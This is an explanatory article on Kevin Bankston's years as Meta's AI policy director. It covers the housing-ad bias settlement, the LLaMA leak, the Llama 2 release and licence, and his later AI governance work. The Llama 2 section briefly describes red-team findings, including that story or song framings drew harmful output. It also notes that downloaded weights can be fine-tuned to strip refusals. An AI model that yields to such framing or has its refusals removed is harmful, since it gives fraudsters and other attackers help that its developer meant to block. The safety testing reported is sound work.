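# Kevin Bankston at Meta: AI policy work, the Llama releases and later views on open models

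## What was Bankston's job at Meta?

Kevin Bankston is an American lawyer who has worked on free speech, privacy and government surveillance since 2001. He spent about four years at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and was its first AI policy director. Before that, according to Georgetown Law, where he teaches, he worked almost entirely for civil liberties groups. He first litigated internet speech cases at the American Civil Liberties Union, then spent nearly ten years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, where he was a lead counsel in lawsuits over the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping. In 2012 he moved to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington to run its work on free expression, and he later directed the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank. He joined Meta in 2019, when it was still called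 Facebook, and returned to CDT in 2023 as Senior Advisor on AI Governance.

Bankston worked at Meta when it released the LLaMA and Llama 2 models in 2023, and he has since argued against broad restrictions on models like these.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. On The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast from the Wharton business school, Bankston described the weights as a mathematical map of language on which related words, such as "dog" and "puppy", lie close together. A model cannot produce output without its weights. Someone who has them can run the model and change its behaviour, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

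The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's website or a paid programming interface. With an open-weight model, the public can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. People often call such models "open source", but open source AI is a stricter standard that also covers the licence, the code and information about the training data. Bankston avoids using the term loosely because, he says, weights are not source code and no human can read them, and some developers' licences restrict what people may do with the model, which an open source licence normally does not. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, the lawyer Heather Meeker likewise finds open source AI harder to define than open source software.

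### Title and duties

Some profiles call Bankston Meta's privacy policy director and others its AI policy director. He started with the first title. In his farewell letter, New America's *Passing the Torch to OTI's Next Generation* (2019), he announced on 23 April 2019 that he would join Facebook in mid-June as "a Director of Privacy Policy", and New America (2019) used the same title in its press release. The job included AI from the beginning, as he was also to grow a team that would build privacy and responsibility into "emerging technologies like AI and machine learning". Georgetown Law now describes him as the first AI Policy Director for the whole four years. Probably his title changed at some point as the AI work grew, and the later biographies apply the new title to the whole period. A four-year term roughly fits the other dates, since it would have ended in mid-2023 and CDT launched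 its AI Governance Lab, which Bankston co-founded, that autumn.

Bankston founded Meta's AI policy team, which advised product teams on hard questions about their AI systems. He was also one of several founding leaders of Responsible AI, a product organisation that consulted for the other product groups. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an engineer who had built much of Facebook's machine learning, headed it. Outside the company, Bankston dealt with policymakers, academic experts and the civil society groups he had come from.

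In *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, a profile for an association of privacy professionals, Bryant reports why Bankston took the job. Facebook was a leader in building AI in 2019 but, in his view, not in showing that it did so responsibly, and he found the chance to work on both sides of the problem "incredibly appealing". He also trusted his future boss, Rob Sherman, then the company's deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman had authority inside the company, and Bankston expected Sherman to back unpopular internal arguments and never to make him defend in public something he disagreed with. Bankston gave a more hopeful reason in his 2019 letter, writing that he was joining because he had been a critic and wanted to influence a change of culture that he believed was under way.

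The transparency advocate Alex Howard was less hopeful. Facebook had recently hired three other privacy advocates, and in a Washington Post article that NDTV carried, Howard suggested that the company was acquiring people whose reputations could make up for its lack of public trust. He also pointed out that Bankston would not be among the top executives, so it was unclear how much Bankston could decide. That doubt was fair, since Bankston later described the job only as advising, arguing and designing processes, and did not claim any power to stop a product.

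### Pillars, reviews and the 2021 criticism

Bankston says that, with Sherman's support, he built a team, a clearer process for reviewing products, and a set of principles that the company called "pillars". Facebook (2021) published five of them that June: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. It drew them largely from guidelines by a European Commission expert group and the OECD's AI principles.

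The reviews behind the pillars were at very different stages. The most established was Privacy Review, a company-wide process for assessing how a product collects, uses and shares personal information. Fairness was one of its eight core expectations, so fairness questions about an AI product could come up there too. A panel of specialists offered "Fairness Consultations" to teams that wanted help. Engineers could also use Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how accurate a model is for different groups of users, such as whether a speech recogniser works equally well for different accents. Facebook hoped eventually to require every product team to set fairness goals. It had only begun to develop an AI-specific impact assessment.

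Three months earlier, the journalist Karen Hao had reported in MIT Technology Review, in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), that fairness testing was still largely optional. None of the teams working directly on the news feed or the ad service had to do it. Her larger complaint was that Responsible AI never got a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation and deepened polarisation. The team grew out of a small group that Quiñonero Candela set up in April 2018 to study the social effects of Facebook's algorithms, and its early ideas included hiding extreme comments by default. In September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump accused the platforms of bias against conservatives, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela, and algorithmic bias became the group's top priority. Hao argued that bias work was the safer choice for the company,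 since it might ward off regulation without slowing growth.

Facebook denied that this was its motive. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up the team because it was "the right thing to do", and that work on misinformation was spread among the teams with the right expertise. The company had made a similar defence a year earlier in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020), citing more than 60 fact-checking partners and rules for removing the most dangerous falsehoods. In a post on 31 March, three weeks after Hao's article, Facebook (2021) listed misinformation and polarisation among the issues its AI could affect.

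These replies only partly answer the complaint. Fact-checkers deal with posts one at a time, whereas Hao was asking who had the job of changing the ranking models that promoted those posts. She checked the company's list of its other initiatives and found no team with that mandate. Her account of motive is weaker, since it relies on anonymous former employees and the order of events. Hao does not mention Bankston, and Zuckerberg had set the priority nine months before Bankston arrived. But Bankston helped to lead the organisation while that priority was in place, and the case he cites from those years concerns bias.

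### The housing ads case

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated Facebook's housing ads, charged the company with discrimination, and referred the matter to the Justice Department, which filed suit and announced a settlement on 21 June 2022. According to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022), it was the Justice Department's first lawsuit over algorithmic discrimination under the federal Fair Housing Act.

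An ad system can discriminate even when the advertiser does not. Say a landlord advertises a flat to everyone within twenty miles. Each time one of those people scrolls to a slot where an ad could appear, Meta's system holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that decides it:

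total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a person is to click on an ad, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. A model makes the prediction from past behaviour, which differs between groups. In Hao's example, women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men, so the model shows more of those ads to women. It does not need a field marked "sex" to do this, because the pages people like and the ads they clicked before carry much of the same information, and a model that predicts clicks well will learn to use it. This hardly matters for leggings, but when the ad is for a flat, it can mean that people of one race rarely see the listing.

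Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* quotes the government's allegation that Meta fed its system information "related to" users' sex and race and used it to predict which ads were relevant to which users. The parties settled, so no court ruled on how much the algorithms depended on such information.

According to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe protected traits, and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. The penalty was trivial for Meta. Meta also promised to build a new system to reduce the skew in ad delivery itself, which was the most demanding term.

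To do that, Meta had to measure the skew. For sex it could use what people put in their profiles, but it did not have its users' race on file. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the system, describes how Meta estimates race from surname and zip code, using census statistics on how common each surname and each neighbourhood is among different groups. This gives a probability for each person, which is unreliable for an individual but usable in bulk. To protect privacy, the system then totals impressions (single showings of an ad to one person) in batches and mixes in random noise, a technique known as differential privacy.

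The system then compares two distributions for each ad. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that went to people in the ad's target audience over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this particular ad's impressions. The gap between them is what Meta calls variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

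Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the ad's impressions are split 12%, 18%, 60% and 10% among those groups. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and half of that is 10. So a tenth of the impressions would have to go to people in different groups for the ad to match its eligible audience.

Meta corrects the skew during the ad auction. When a housing ad competes to be shown to a user, a trained controller takes in the ad's latest measured skew and a numerical summary of the user's behaviour that leaves out sex and race. It then raises the advertiser's bid, leaves it alone or, in one version, lowers it. Separate controllers for sex and race vote on the bid, and a tie means no increase. In training, the controller is rewarded when a higher bid leads to an impression for a group the ad has under-served, and penalised when the impression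 goes to an over-served group. In effect, it learns which patterns of behaviour go with which group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) therefore concludes that, if the system works, the end effect is the same as if it had used race and sex directly.

In a two-week live test, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the better version cut the number of ads missing the 10% variance threshold by 76% for gender and 54% for race, compared with ads outside the test. These are relative falls, and the paper does not give the starting levels. The government and Meta agreed on absolute targets in January 2023. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must stay within 10% variance for gender and 81% for estimated race.

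The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance and had issued five reports by the end of 2024. Meta pays the firm, and the government consented to its selection. Guidehouse recomputes the variance from totals that Meta supplies, so it can find calculation errors but has little means of checking whether the totals are accurate.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the correction on. The ads were for things like hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. Without the correction, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the correction, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender skew was mostly small even without the correction.

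Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the corrected ads, which will naturally be close to their own average. The experiment is good evidence that the system moves different ads towards the same racial mix, but Meta's figures are needed to tell whether that mix is the right one.

Corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost advertisers 12% more. The gap for the hair product ad narrowed partly because both groups saw less of it, which happened in four of six comparisons. The settlement permits this. It measures balance by impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

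Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, with poor results. The hair product ad went to an audience that was 60 to 65% Black with no correction, 43 to 44% under the housing label, and 55 to 60% under the job and credit labels. The comparison involved only one ad and three audiences, but the correction was much weaker where Meta had volunteered it than where a court required it. When the targets were agreed, the Justice Department said the court's supervision would run until 27 June 2026.

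Bankston's own role in this work is unclear. Bryant writes in her profile that his experience at Meta "included finding a solution" to detecting and reducing bias without users' demographic data, in response to the HUD action. Her phrase could mean anything from designing the method to supervising the people who did. On the podcast, Bankston gave the credit to Miranda Bogen, a member of his policy team who now directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, and called her work on race and gender bias in ad delivery "groundbreaking". Meta's technical paper has twelve authors, including Bogen but not Bankston. Most likely, he led the policy team that worked on the problem, while Bogen and Meta's engineers worked out the solution.

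## How did Meta come to release its models, and what part did Bankston play?

Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the model leaked online within about a week. That July, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. No known public document shows that Bankston took part in either decision, and he says he was on parental leave for much of the time Meta was deciding.

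### LLaMA and the leak

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, Meta offered the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Parameters are essentially the weights, and their number measures the model's size. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. People at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta justified the release by arguing that few researchers had the computing power to train or run large language models, which made it hard to study why such models produce biased, toxic or false text.

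The design also suited people without a data centre. Earlier research had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that a developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. So they trained fairly small models for unusually long, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests, and it could run on a single graphics chip. Training the largest version took 2,048 chips about three weeks. The team used only publicly available data, two thirds of it from the web archive Common Crawl, and described this choice as compatible with open-sourcing the models.

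Someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the forum 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to take down. Fortune (2023) reported five days later that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak and asked how Meta had assessed the risk (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating AI. But they thought the leak was predictable, and that Meta appeared not to have seriously considered what would happen if the model got out. As an example, they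 wrote that LLaMA would produce a note pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT would refuse.

The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a raw model that only continued text. Still, Meta had chosen to distribute a raw model, with an application form and a licence as the main protection. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through a programming interface, or inside a restricted system on its own computers. Either would have allowed much research without giving anyone a copy, though not research that needs direct access to the weights.

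Several researchers and developers defended the release to VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did not think the risk was unacceptable, because the LLaMA models were smaller and less capable than the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also argued that withholding LLaMA would have changed little, because a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, which he considered a better model. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training data for its own open models, said that spammers had much cheaper tools. He added that nobody restricts programming languages, even though people can write malicious programs in any of them.

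LLaMA's main aim was to get more out of fewer parameters, so size was a poor guide here. Manning's claim about Falcon also looks doubtful. In Meta's later comparison, the largest LLaMA beat the 40-billion-parameter Falcon in all eight categories, from coding to reading comprehension. These are Meta's figures, but for Falcon it used the better of its own result and any published one. Other capable open models were arriving anyway, however, so that part of the argument holds. Prakash was right about bulk spam, but his point applies less to a letter tailored to one victim, which is closer to the senators' example.

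### What a developer gives up with the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can log it, notice an account generating hundreds of fraudulent letters, and close that account. If users find a way around the model's refusals, the developer can change the model for everyone at once.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without connecting to the developer, so the developer cannot see their requests or cut them off. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one and pass it on. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, which may deter an identifiable company but is little use against an anonymous fraudster. The senators made the same point about LLaMA, that bad actors would always have access to it.

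Meta replied to this argument in 2024, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency then studying open-weight models. Meta argued that closed models give "an illusion of security", since they can leak too, and that after a leak only the developer knows enough about the model to limit the damage. LLaMA had shown how easily a restricted model can leak. But a developer can make a leak less likely, for example by not sending copies to outside researchers, whereas a developer that publishes a model is certain to lose control of it. How much harm follows depends on the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the tools people already have, and Bankston's later argument centres on this risk.

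### Llama 2

Meta dropped the application process for its next model, Llama 2. On 18 July 2023, it announced that the model was free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 40% more text than the first LLaMA. Meta released each size as a raw model and as a chat model, Llama 2-Chat. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because there had not been time for enough red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

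The team did much more to make the chat models safe than Meta had done for LLaMA. One method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which they preferred, and the team trained the chat model to give answers that the second model scored highly. Another method was context distillation. The researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous request, recorded the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This sometimes made a good answer vaguer, so they kept the new answer only when a model trained to judge safety scored it higher.

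More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, policy and responsible AI. They found, for instance, that early versions would often write content in a song or story that they refused to write when asked directly. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts each tester found that drew unsafe responses fell from 1.8 an hour to 0.45. The testers also tried to get help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings on these topics "marginal" and say they were mitigated, but give no figures.

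In a separate test, the team gave Llama 2-Chat and its competitors about 2,000 hostile prompts, and three people judged each answer. The 34-billion chat model, which Meta held back, broke the safety rules about 4% of the time. Falcon also had a rate of about 4%, though often because it answered in only a sentence or two. Touvron and colleagues warn that the rules probably favoured their own model, and all the testing was in English.

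The larger weakness is that this work went into the chat models, but Meta also published the raw ones. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could use a raw model instead of removing the refusals from a chat model. Meta left developers to deal with this, telling them to take particular care with the raw models and to test any product for its intended use. It gave them a Responsible Use Guide, which covers safe development and deployment, and sample code for checking what users type and what the model answers. These are useful to developers who want a safe product, but they are optional.

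Llama 2 came out six weeks after the senators' letter, and its paper covers much of what they had found missing from the February release. The letter is unlikely to be the main reason for this coverage, because the tuning and red teaming had taken several months.

### The licence

Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, objected. Under the licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Users also had to follow an Acceptable Use Policy, and they could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

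Fortune (2023) noted that the limit would apply to social media rivals such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users. On The Road to Accountable AI, Bankston said he thought the main targets were Google and Microsoft. Microsoft was also Meta's launch partner, so the clause served more to make the largest companies negotiate than to ban them. Bankston gave Meta some credit for counting users only at the time of release, because a start-up that built on Llama and later grew past the limit would keep its rights.

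According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, an open source licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. Meta's user limit discriminates against some users, and its use policy discriminates against some fields of work. The policy ruled out work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, for example, some of which could be very beneficial. The Initiative also objects to requiring users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. More generally, it argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets partly because its licence did not restrict its use.

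Meta argued in its comments to the NTIA that "open source" has a settled meaning for software but a less clear one for AI, where a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private. That difficulty is real, but it does not answer this objection, because a rule that shuts out certain users and uses would also stop ordinary software from counting as open source.

Bankston agrees that Llama's licence is "definitely not an open source license", though he called some of its departures from open source terms arguably good. He was most critical of the ban on using Llama's output to build other models, because training a small model on a large one's answers is a powerful way to get a cheaper model. Meta later lifted the ban but required the new models to carry the label "Built with Llama". Bankston wanted Meta to drop that requirement too.

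### Why Meta gave the models away

Meta's stated reasons for releasing its models changed with its audience. It released LLaMA for research. With Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues also argued that release would help competition, because small businesses could build on a model they could never afford to train, and that many outside users would find problems a company's own staff would miss. By 2024, when it wrote to a US government agency, Meta put American influence first. It argued that American technology would become the standard if developers around the world built on American models, and that other countries would fill the gap if the US restricted those models.

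Bankston gave a more commercial explanation on the podcast, stressing that he was revealing nothing confidential. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and want to sell access to AI models along with it. Meta has no such business and uses AI in its own consumer products, so it loses little when others get the model free, and it can adopt the improvements they make. OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to establish closed models that customers pay for, and a free alternative would slow them down. He compared this to a leaked Google memo, whose author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models.

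A commercial motive explains Llama 2 better than it explains LLaMA. The first model's licence ruled out commercial use, so no business could legally have replaced a paid service with it. The research reason fits that release well enough. The Llama 2 licence is harder to explain by research or openness alone, as neither requires a limit on very large companies or a ban on using the model to improve other firms' models. Both terms make sense if Meta wanted wide use without helping its main competitors. The two accounts can both be true, since a company can believe that openness is good for research and also notice that it hurts its rivals.

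Outside supporters had mixed interests too. More than a hundred people signed Meta's statement backing the Llama 2 release. They included academics from several continents, but also Prakash, seven people from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and executives from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell the chips used to run such models.

### Bankston's part

While giving this commercial explanation, Bankston said that people inside Facebook had probably followed reasoning much like that in the Google memo, that he would neither confirm nor deny it, and that he "was on parental leave for much of this decision making". He did not say which release he meant, but he had been describing Meta's position after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it could be LLaMA, Llama 2 or both. Because he said "much of", he may also have had some involvement before or after the leave.

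Bankston's four years at Meta would have ended around the time of the Llama 2 release, but he did not say which month he left, so it is unclear from his dates whether he was still there when it came out.

In the Llama 2 paper, the research team thanks 14 people from legal, policy, communications, marketing and privacy who "helped guide us through the release". Bankston is not among them, but the list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete. It also concerns help with the release, not the decision to release the model. The senators had asked Zuckerberg who was consulted about the risks of LLaMA and how the company reached its decision. A full answer would probably show whether the AI policy team had a say. When VentureBeat asked about the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment.

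The one link between Bankston and the releases is indirect. Meta told the NTIA in its 2024 comments that it designs its open releases around the five pillars it published in 2021, which Bankston says he built. So his work supplied the terms Meta later used to defend its releases. It is not known whether he supported or opposed opening LLaMA or Llama 2 at the time, or gave any advice on it.

### From Llama 3 to Muse

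Meta told the NTIA that it decided case by case whether to publish a model, and that a very advanced one might go to researchers first. It had already restricted Audiobox, an audio model that could help people impersonate a voice, to a small group of researchers, while giving the public a demonstration and a paper. It had also not opened a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta considered cost as well as safety. It wrote that the next generation of models was expected to cost more than a billion dollars each to train, and that a developer might therefore find that publishing one made no business sense "at first, or even at all".

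Meta nevertheless went on to release Llama 3 and Llama 4 on similar terms. It kept the 700-million-user limit in the Llama 3.2 licence and in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*. Some conditions became stricter. The Open Source Initiative complained in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the newer licences excluded people in the European Union without explanation.

Llama 4 was a public disappointment. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained why in a July 2026 interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Meta had put every promising idea it had into Llama 3 and hadn't realised that nobody was exploring new approaches for the next model. Meta fell behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a large model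 for each piece of text. Zuckerberg then made AI the basis of the whole company rather than one bet among several, and hired new researchers, including Alexandr Wang, who had signed the Llama 2 statement as head of the data company Scale AI.

The newer models are called Muse, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the day the interview appeared. Bosworth said that Meta also rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its internal development. He wants Meta to have a competitive model partly to limit how much those companies can charge. In Bankston's explanation, Meta put pressure on its rivals by giving its models to their customers. The bargaining power Bosworth described comes from owning a good model, and Meta would have it even if it never published the weights.

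## What does Bankston say he learned inside the company?

Bankston says Meta taught him to tell whether a company really cannot do something or is making excuses. He also learned that employees who argue for safer products need a powerful ally above them, and he returned to CDT sceptical of broad AI rules.

He drew these lessons in three friendly interviews. The first was with the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, soon after CDT launched its AI Governance Lab in autumn 2023. The second was for Bryant's profile, also after the launch, and the third was his 2024 appearance on The Road to Accountable AI. Bryant's profile belongs to a series on notable people in the field, and the podcast's host told listeners that he himself had signed CDT's open letter about open models. Bankston spoke mostly in general terms and told the host he would not reveal anything confidential. He has not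 discussed Meta's internal practices in any known interview since then.

Explaining his departure on the podcast, Bankston said he had done a lot of good work at Meta, but the job was stressful and time-consuming and his wife had just had a baby. He did not leave in protest, though he told Bryant that he had not always agreed with Meta's choices, while he worked there or since. He did not say which choices he disagreed with.

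### Excuses and real limits

Bankston told Bryant that people who have worked on both sides can "call B.S." when a company wrongly says it can't do something. They can also tell other advocates when the company is right, which is useful because a company can easily dismiss a campaign for something impossible.

He gave no example of a false claim, but the housing ads case shows what one might look like. Meta could truthfully have said that it had no record of its users' race. If it had added that it therefore could not measure racial skew, that claim would have been false, as its own method of estimating race later showed. A lawyer who had never worked with such systems might have accepted both statements.

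This kind of knowledge dates quickly. Bankston knows first-hand what Meta could do up to 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. His judgement may also be hard for others to check, because he can't tell them his reason for doubting a company if that reason is confidential.

### Allies inside the company

In the launch interview, Bankston told the IAPP that he had learned how best to support people inside companies who argue for AI ethics and have to change their leaders' minds. He told Bryant that he had been "very lucky" to work for Rob Sherman, who could "back my plays" and get him the resources to build a team.

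An outside group cannot give anyone a bigger team, and Bankston did not explain what it can do instead. Miranda Bogen, who runs the lab, came closer to explaining this. She told the IAPP that people see AI expertise as coming only from the companies that build AI, and that she and Bankston wanted to bring it to advocates and "counterbalance that conversation". Presumably this expertise can help employees too, since someone who wants a product tested can point to a published standard or a method that other companies already use, which is harder to dismiss than a personal opinion.

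### Rules for particular uses

Bankston wants AI regulation soon, but he told Bryant that a very broad or vague attempt would probably be "a waste of a lot of people's time and effort", because nobody yet knows which ways of detecting and reducing risks are practical. He would rather ask how to regulate a particular type of model in a particular use. That means identifying the risk, what data and technology could reduce it, and what would get companies to build and use the remedy.

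The housing settlement is a good example of such a rule. It covers one product and sets numerical targets, so Meta's engineers knew what they had to build.

But the settlement came out of a broad law, the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which bans housing discrimination in general terms. Congress could not have had ad auctions in mind when it passed the act. The government applied the general ban to a new technology and then worked out specific targets with the company. If the law had listed only practices known in 1968, there might have been no case. A narrow remit can also leave out what matters most, which was Hao's complaint about Responsible AI's focus on bias. So Bankston's advice works better for the rules companies have to carry out than for the laws behind them.

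He also told Bryant that the field did not have enough experts to develop good practices, apply them consistently, or check whether others were doing so. Companies were also struggling to organise the work, because a general-purpose model takes in and produces all kinds of content. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address, the privacy, trust and safety, and compliance teams all have a reason to deal with it. Bankston called the shortage of experts a "huge opportunity" for privacy professionals.

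His other two points, both from the launch interview, are general policy views more than lessons from Meta. The EU was still finalising its AI Act, and the IAPP asked him about the pressure on the US to legislate. "I don't think it's a race," Bankston said. He said the EU's speed might be a reason for the US to follow it, or to try something different and avoid duplicating the work.

He also said that regulators should be able to deal with existential risks and present harms at once, and should keep paying attention to the everyday systems that already affect people's lives. On the podcast in 2024, he described people who fear losing control of a superintelligent AI as intelligent and sincere, but he thought it more likely that AI would help someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. His concern about everyday AI is natural after four years of work on systems that select what billions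 of people see, though many civil liberties lawyers share it without having worked at Meta.

### The AI Governance Lab

Bankston and Bogen set up the lab at CDT to work on the practical questions he thought broad proposals left out. Bogen had been Meta's policy lead on fairness and, according to her National Fair Housing Alliance biography, had helped build company-wide governance practices.

Bankston told Bryant that the lab was less concerned with lobbying policymakers than with developing practices and standards that could later support policy proposals. Bogen similarly told the IAPP that nearly everyone can agree on high-level principles, but whether a measure holds developers to account depends on the details of implementation. According to CDT, the lab's outside advisers include Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share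 open models.

By late 2025 the lab was also working on newer systems. CDT's *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*, an email to supporters, mentions practical advice on personalised AI and on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. CDT had published a report with the Ada Lovelace Institute on AI assurance, which means checking that AI works as intended. The lab was pressing developers to reveal more about their safety training, including the data they use and the specifications for how a model should behave.

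Greater openness about safety training would partly solve the problem with Bankston's first lesson, because researchers who can examine the data and tests themselves have less need of a former employee to tell them whether a company is bluffing. The email does not name any company that changed its practice because of the lab, so it is hard to tell how far the approach has worked.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

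Meta had already closed a similar team while Bankston worked there. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in the company's products, during cost-cutting in September 2022.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team next, a few months after Bankston left. According to Reuters (2023), Meta said on 18 November 2023 that it was moving the team's members to other groups, most to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta wanted them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. For the UK's AI Safety Summit at the start of that month, Meta had written that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team".

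The company's reason has some merit. Hao had found that the old team had little influence over the most important systems, and a specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem in time to fix it. But that specialist now works in a group whose main job is to ship a product. Meta did not say who would settle disagreements between the specialist and the group, or who would look for harms that no single product group was responsible for.

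Sherman still held the same post in spring 2026, according to the career profile in Stackforce's *Rob Sherman*. So a senior backer can keep his job while a team he supported disappears. But this is an imperfect test of Bankston's lesson, because Responsible AI was a product organisation with its own head, and Sherman may have had little say over it. It is not publicly known what happened to Bankston's policy team.

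According to the profile, Sherman also "defined and executed the policy framework" for releasing the Llama models. If that is right, Bankston's boss ran the policy side of the releases, which makes it more likely that Bankston at least knew about the discussions, though it does not show what he advised.

### Automating the risk reviews

When Bankston worked at Meta, people carried out nearly all of its product reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. Risk assessors previously had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms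 for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams request a human review, but no longer by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But Allyn and Bond found that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

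Sherman defended the new tool publicly in a June 2025 LinkedIn post, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. He wrote that the tool flagged the legal and policy requirements for a product, did not make decisions about risk, and saved experts time. His description fits with what Allyn and Bond reported. If the software only lists the requirements and the product team confirms that it has met them, nobody outside the team judges the risk of a routine product before launch.

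Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that this worried him because most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, thought that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, as long as people kept a check on it. She is right about scale, since Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year. A good system might also apply a known rule more consistently than hundreds of reviewers would. Cases that no written rule covers yet are harder, and a product team may not recognise one when it fills in the form.

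In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, said the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them afterwards, and people would still review anything high-risk or new. Bankston had said the field was short of trained people, but Meta had decided it could manage with fewer. The company still says that more than 3,000 of its employees focus mainly on privacy.

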